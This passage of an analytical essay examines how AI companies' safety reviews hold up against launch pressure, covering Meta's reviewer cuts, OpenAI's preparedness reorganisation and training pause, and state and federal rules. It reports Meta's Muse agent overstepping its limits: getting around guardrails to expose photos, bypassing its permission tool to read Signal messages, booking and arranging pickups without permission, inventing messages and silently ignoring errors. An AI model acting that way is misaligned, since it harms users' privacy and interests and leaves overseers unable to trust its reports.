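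Radical Compliance finds this explanation plausible, since Meta had grown quickly and erratically and may well have had clumsy processes to replace. But Meta hasn't published the error rates needed to support the claim "more accurate". The size of the teams before the cut is also unclear, so 100 people could be a small or large share of the staff.

Cutting review capacity to save money can add to the pressure from a launch date, though it isn't the same as giving in to one. In a standard queueing model, the average case spends 1/(c − a) weeks in review, where c is the number of cases reviewers can handle in a week and a is the number that arrive. If reviewers can handle 20 cases a week and 16 arrive, the average is a quarter of a week. If the company cuts capacity by 15%, to 17, the average rises to a full week. Product teams that once waited a day or so would then have a reason to ask for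 exemptions. Software could prevent this by taking cases away from reviewers, as Meta says its software does, provided it takes the right ones.

### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, set up a Preparedness team alongside the Safety Advisory Group, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. In an August 2026 report that OpenAI disputes, the Financial Times said the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and had described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing.

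OpenAI has denied the newspaper's story, but the two disagree mostly about whether what remains should count as a team. A spokesperson told Constantin that OpenAI's research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper had reported much the same arrangement, with senior staff in existing teams taking over each subject, and has not withdrawn its story. Nobody seems to have lost a job.

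For an internal review, it matters more who puts the separate results together, because the dangers overlap. OpenAI warns in its own framework that a model good enough at hacking might get around the sandboxes and monitoring the company uses to track every other risk. A biology specialist might not think of that. Constantin argues that no single team now sees all the risks together, though Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could. If they do, the reorganisation may have done very little harm. It would be more worrying if the specialists now answered day to day to managers with a model to ship, but neither account makes clear whether they do.

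### Waivers, and standards that depend on rivals

Waivers leave the least public evidence because the large companies don't appear to publish when they grant them. The closest examples are the disputed attempt that Murati described and Microsoft's test of Bing in India.

A company can avoid needing a waiver by changing the rule first. In February 2026, Axios reported, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause training powerful models if their abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Its argument was about what would happen if one developer paused while others did not. A public revision at least lets outsiders compare the old rule with the new one, which a private exemption does not.

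OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a clause for the same problem. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

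There is a reasonable case for the clause, because if anyone can get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict refusals at OpenAI will frustrate honest researchers and hardly slow down an attacker. But every developer can reason this way at once. Suppose five companies each have a model, and an attacker has an independent 30% chance of getting what they want from each. An attacker who tries all five succeeds 83% of the time. If one company cuts the chance for its model to 5%, the attacker still succeeds 77% of the time, so that company could fairly say that its safeguards make little difference. If all five companies did the same, the attacker's chance would fall to 23%.

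OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, which stops it from sinking to the level of the least careful company, but it and other developers could still settle just above that level. Much also depends on what counts as a "meaningful" increase in risk, for which the framework gives no figure.

Under a less conspicuous passage that may matter more, the Safety Advisory Group takes into account the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether any model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI doesn't have to announce when this affects a decision, so rivals' behaviour could influence an ordinary approval without anyone invoking the clause.

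### Muse: a launch that waited

Muse, Meta's AI agent, can send email, book travel and shop for its user. The app had more than 10 million downloads in about its first ten weeks, according to Paul's (2026) Reuters investigation, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*. Meta waited to release Muse even though it had a strong commercial reason to launch early, since it is counting on the app for billions of dollars in revenue.

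Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Paul that the company had put off the release in April 2026 to make Muse more secure. Shah said Muse had "hit the minimum bar" by the launch on 8 September. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later used the delay as an argument against a coordinated slowdown in AI. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had held Muse back for several months without asking its competitors to do the same.

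The delay is good evidence that Meta can move a launch date, but weaker evidence about the standard Muse had to meet, because Shah didn't explain what that standard was or who decided Muse had met it.

Meta's *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes a design that assumes attackers will sometimes reach the agent through the material it reads. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a separate computer in the cloud. The agent runs in a closed compartment inside that machine and is never given the user's real passwords. Other models inspect the main model's inputs and outputs. A component called Sentinel checks every interaction with the outside world, and the agent cannot override it.

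Meta's staff had used Muse since early 2026, and Sheasha lists red teaming and a private bug bounty among the tests. At launch, Meta opened the bounty to everyone, with rewards of up to $300,000. Someone who tricks Muse with hidden instructions can earn up to $130,000, even if the attack affects only one user. These rewards give outsiders a strong incentive to keep testing Muse after launch. Sheasha concedes that Muse will still make mistakes.

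Employees were still finding problems in launch week. Paul saw an internal post saying that an agent asked to identify the toys in pictures of a child's birthday party had got around its guardrails and exposed somebody's iCloud photos. Another employee had asked Muse to watch for tickets that sell out quickly, but it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and ignored some errors without reporting them. Other employees were delighted, including one who had relied on Muse throughout a three-week honeymoon.

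These posts don't prove that Meta overruled anyone. Staff who test a product are supposed to find faults, and Meta may have fixed these before they reached the public. But the exposed photos are the kind of failure that a launch gate should catch, and Meta did not comment on them. Major technical and security incidents inside Meta had also risen 40% in a year, and the time staff spent dealing with them had risen 70%, which may have left less time to look for other faults.

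Later that month, a user named Matt Robb let Muse handle a sale on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a price, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup before Robb realised that anyone was coming. Meta said it was investigating. Sood (2026) points out in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones it already had. If it already had permission, the fault lay in the permission itself, because few people who let an agent sell something for them are thinking about a stranger coming to their home.

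### What Reuters found in November

Paul's investigation drew on more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted behaviour. One employee was chatting with Muse about the weather for fishing when Muse added the balances of two bank accounts, though the employee had never discussed banking with it. Another got a reminder to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service that she had not knowingly connected. In *‘An extreme privacy violation’*, Constantin (2026) mentions a third, whose agent booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission.

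Reuters couldn't establish whether the bank balances belonged to other users, and Muse may have made them up. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team told colleagues that built-in prompts push Muse to engage people between sessions, and that it seemed to be inventing messages in response. Muse's design makes invention more believable, because a leak between two users would have to cross from one virtual machine to another or happen somewhere else in the system. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) treats the invention as confirmed.

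According to Meta, Muse did not leak bank details. The fault came from a feature meant to bring people back to the app, so there was no attacker for a red team to imitate. Testers could have found it by leaving Muse on for a week and reading what it sent them. As with ChatGPT's flattery, safety reviewers would have needed to question something that probably looked good in the usage figures.

The Signal messages were real. Reuters worked with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies the effects of AI, to try to reproduce the problem. When they asked Muse to read Signal messages on an Android phone, it got the text from the phone's notifications. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and accessibility tools. The same requests failed on an iPhone. In both successful cases, Muse bypassed the "Connector" tool, which lets users choose the apps it may use.

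Meta called the examples "isolated incidents". It said Muse can access other apps only with permissions that people explicitly grant, and that it had already dealt with many of the invented messages. It also told Ma that Android users must opt in to notification access and Mac users confirm their choice twice. But a Meta employee had found notification access switched on by default. Even if users must opt in, they can do so without realising that notifications contain private messages.

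The problem lies in intake as much as in testing. If a product team answered "What data can it read?" with a list of connected apps, the list would omit everything that appears in a notification or on the screen. A reviewer who relied on it would have had no reason to ask about Signal.

"Isolated" is also hard to judge without a rate. If all of Meta's roughly 76,000 employees used Muse and 24 of them each reported one problem, that would be about one person in 3,200. The same rate among 10 million users would affect about 3,200 people. The true rate could be much higher, because far fewer employees may have used Muse and many who had trouble may not have posted. It could also be lower, because Meta says its employees have different versions of Muse from the public, including some functions the public doesn't have.

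That last point helps Meta less than it might seem, because if employees use a different product, their months of testing are weaker evidence that the public one is safe.

Paul's account does not prove that the launch date caused these failures. Meta may have lacked the right tests, and if so, another month of the same testing would have changed little. The safeguards Sheasha describes mostly protect against an attacker or a misbehaving agent, but several of the reported problems came from features and permissions that Meta built in.

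### Delays that held

In August 2026, OpenAI stopped more work for safety reasons than it ever had before. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened and red-teamed its research systems. When it announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and staff were using smaller runs to look for evidence that the model would behave well. Many other jobs involving Astra were waiting to move to more secure systems, with priority given to safety research. The company wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research.

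Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the company's first such pause, and that its Preparedness Framework had committed it to stop once a model reached the Critical threshold. The written rule probably helped, but it can't fully explain the pause. OpenAI stopped when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, earlier than a strict reading required. Anthropic had also promised in writing to pause, but it changed that promise.

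The break-in at Hugging Face had given OpenAI a stronger reason to pause than any forecast could, because a second attack on another company would have been very hard to excuse. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to that incident, though it named the incident first when it explained the pause. It had also told the White House that it would delay Astra, which made it awkward to change course quietly. OpenAI's leadership chose the delay itself, so no reviewer had to persuade it.

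Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* reports that in the summer of 2025 OpenAI twice postponed a model whose weights it planned to publish, because Sam Altman, its chief executive, wanted more time to review high-risk areas. The Chinese startup Moonshot AI had released a rival model the same week, so OpenAI must have been under considerable pressure to publish. But a company can't take weights back once people have downloaded them. It can reverse an ordinary update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, which makes it tempting to launch first and see what happens.

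These delays, like the one for Muse, all involved products that mattered to the chief executive and had an obvious danger. A team that wants two more weeks to test a refund agent can't cite the chief executive's interest or an obvious danger to support its request.

### Whether outside rules reach ordinary products

Outside rules could help reviewers whose company is in a hurry to launch. But to affect triage, the rules would have to cover the thousands of ordinary products a company sorts each year as well as its few frontier models, and most new rules don't.

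The exception is Meta's $5 billion settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019, which requires a privacy review of every new or modified product before launch. The requirement covers minor app features as well as Muse. Independent audits every two years until 2039 let outsiders check whether the reviews took place.

The order has two large gaps. It concerns privacy, so a chatbot could give dangerous medical advice without violating it. The audits take place every other year, so one may come long after a bad launch. The order also didn't stop Meta from cutting reviewers. According to Radical Compliance, the teams that lost jobs in October 2025 seem to have been the ones responsible for complying with it. The order requires Meta to do the reviews, and Meta maintains that it can do them with fewer people.

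The state laws were written to address a different danger. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and is the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

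These laws could make it harder to rush a frontier model. If a company commits to certain tests in a published framework, an auditor can ask for the results and check the dates. So far, the laws have changed what companies publish more clearly than what companies test. When OpenAI (2026) issued its governance framework for California and the EU, it said the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. An auditor who follows either document will look for catastrophic risks and won't ask why a product such as a shopping assistant was assigned a low risk tier.

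Whistleblower protection has the same limit. California's law mainly protects staff who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law itself, so it would probably do little for a tester who thinks a refund agent needs another week of testing. That tester is more likely to need protection from a bad performance review than from dismissal.

The White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, might go further. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

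"Internal controls" could include how a company sorts its products, or could mean only the security of its strongest models. Which meaning applies will depend on standards due a month after the companies' deadline for hiring auditors. Until the standards are issued, an auditor can check that a company follows its own rules but has no common standard for judging those rules. The six companies do not include IBM or Microsoft, though Microsoft has published more about its product triage than any of the six.

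Some companies already give outside assessors access. In November 2026 OpenAI began to host assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organisations that study AI systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the subjects as the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols cover how assessors talk to employees, settle disputes and publish results, and require them to disclose conflicts of interest. The assessors have better access than most auditors, but their subjects again focus more on frontier models than on how companies choose which products to test.

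| Counterweight | Companies covered | Main requirement | Does it reach the triage of ordinary products? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission order | Meta | Privacy reviews before launch; audits every other year until 2039 | Yes, for privacy |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Published frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Hardly |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Published frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours | Hardly |
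| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Probably not |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Safety teams, outside auditors, minimum standards | Depends on the standards due in January 2027 |
| Embedded assessments | OpenAI | Outside assessors of alignment, safeguards and monitoring | No |

Zuckerberg thinks companies have enough reason to be careful without a coordinated slowdown, because they face "significant liability" for harm. That liability would help counter pressure to launch, since in principle it applies to every product. But Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what Muse does. Although courts may not always accept such terms, a company that expects its customers to bear the loss has less reason to delay a launch.

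Other businesses have also put up some resistance. Apple changed its operating system in November to give people more control over the data that agents use, after a columnist accused Muse of reading private chats on a Mac. JPMorgan Chase won't let agents into customers' accounts, and Amazon won't let Muse shop on its site. These companies are protecting their own interests, and Amazon may not want a competitor's agent between it and its customers. They can still block a product within days, whatever tier its maker gave it, but only if the product needs access to their systems. Muse does, but a refund agent running on its owner's website would not.
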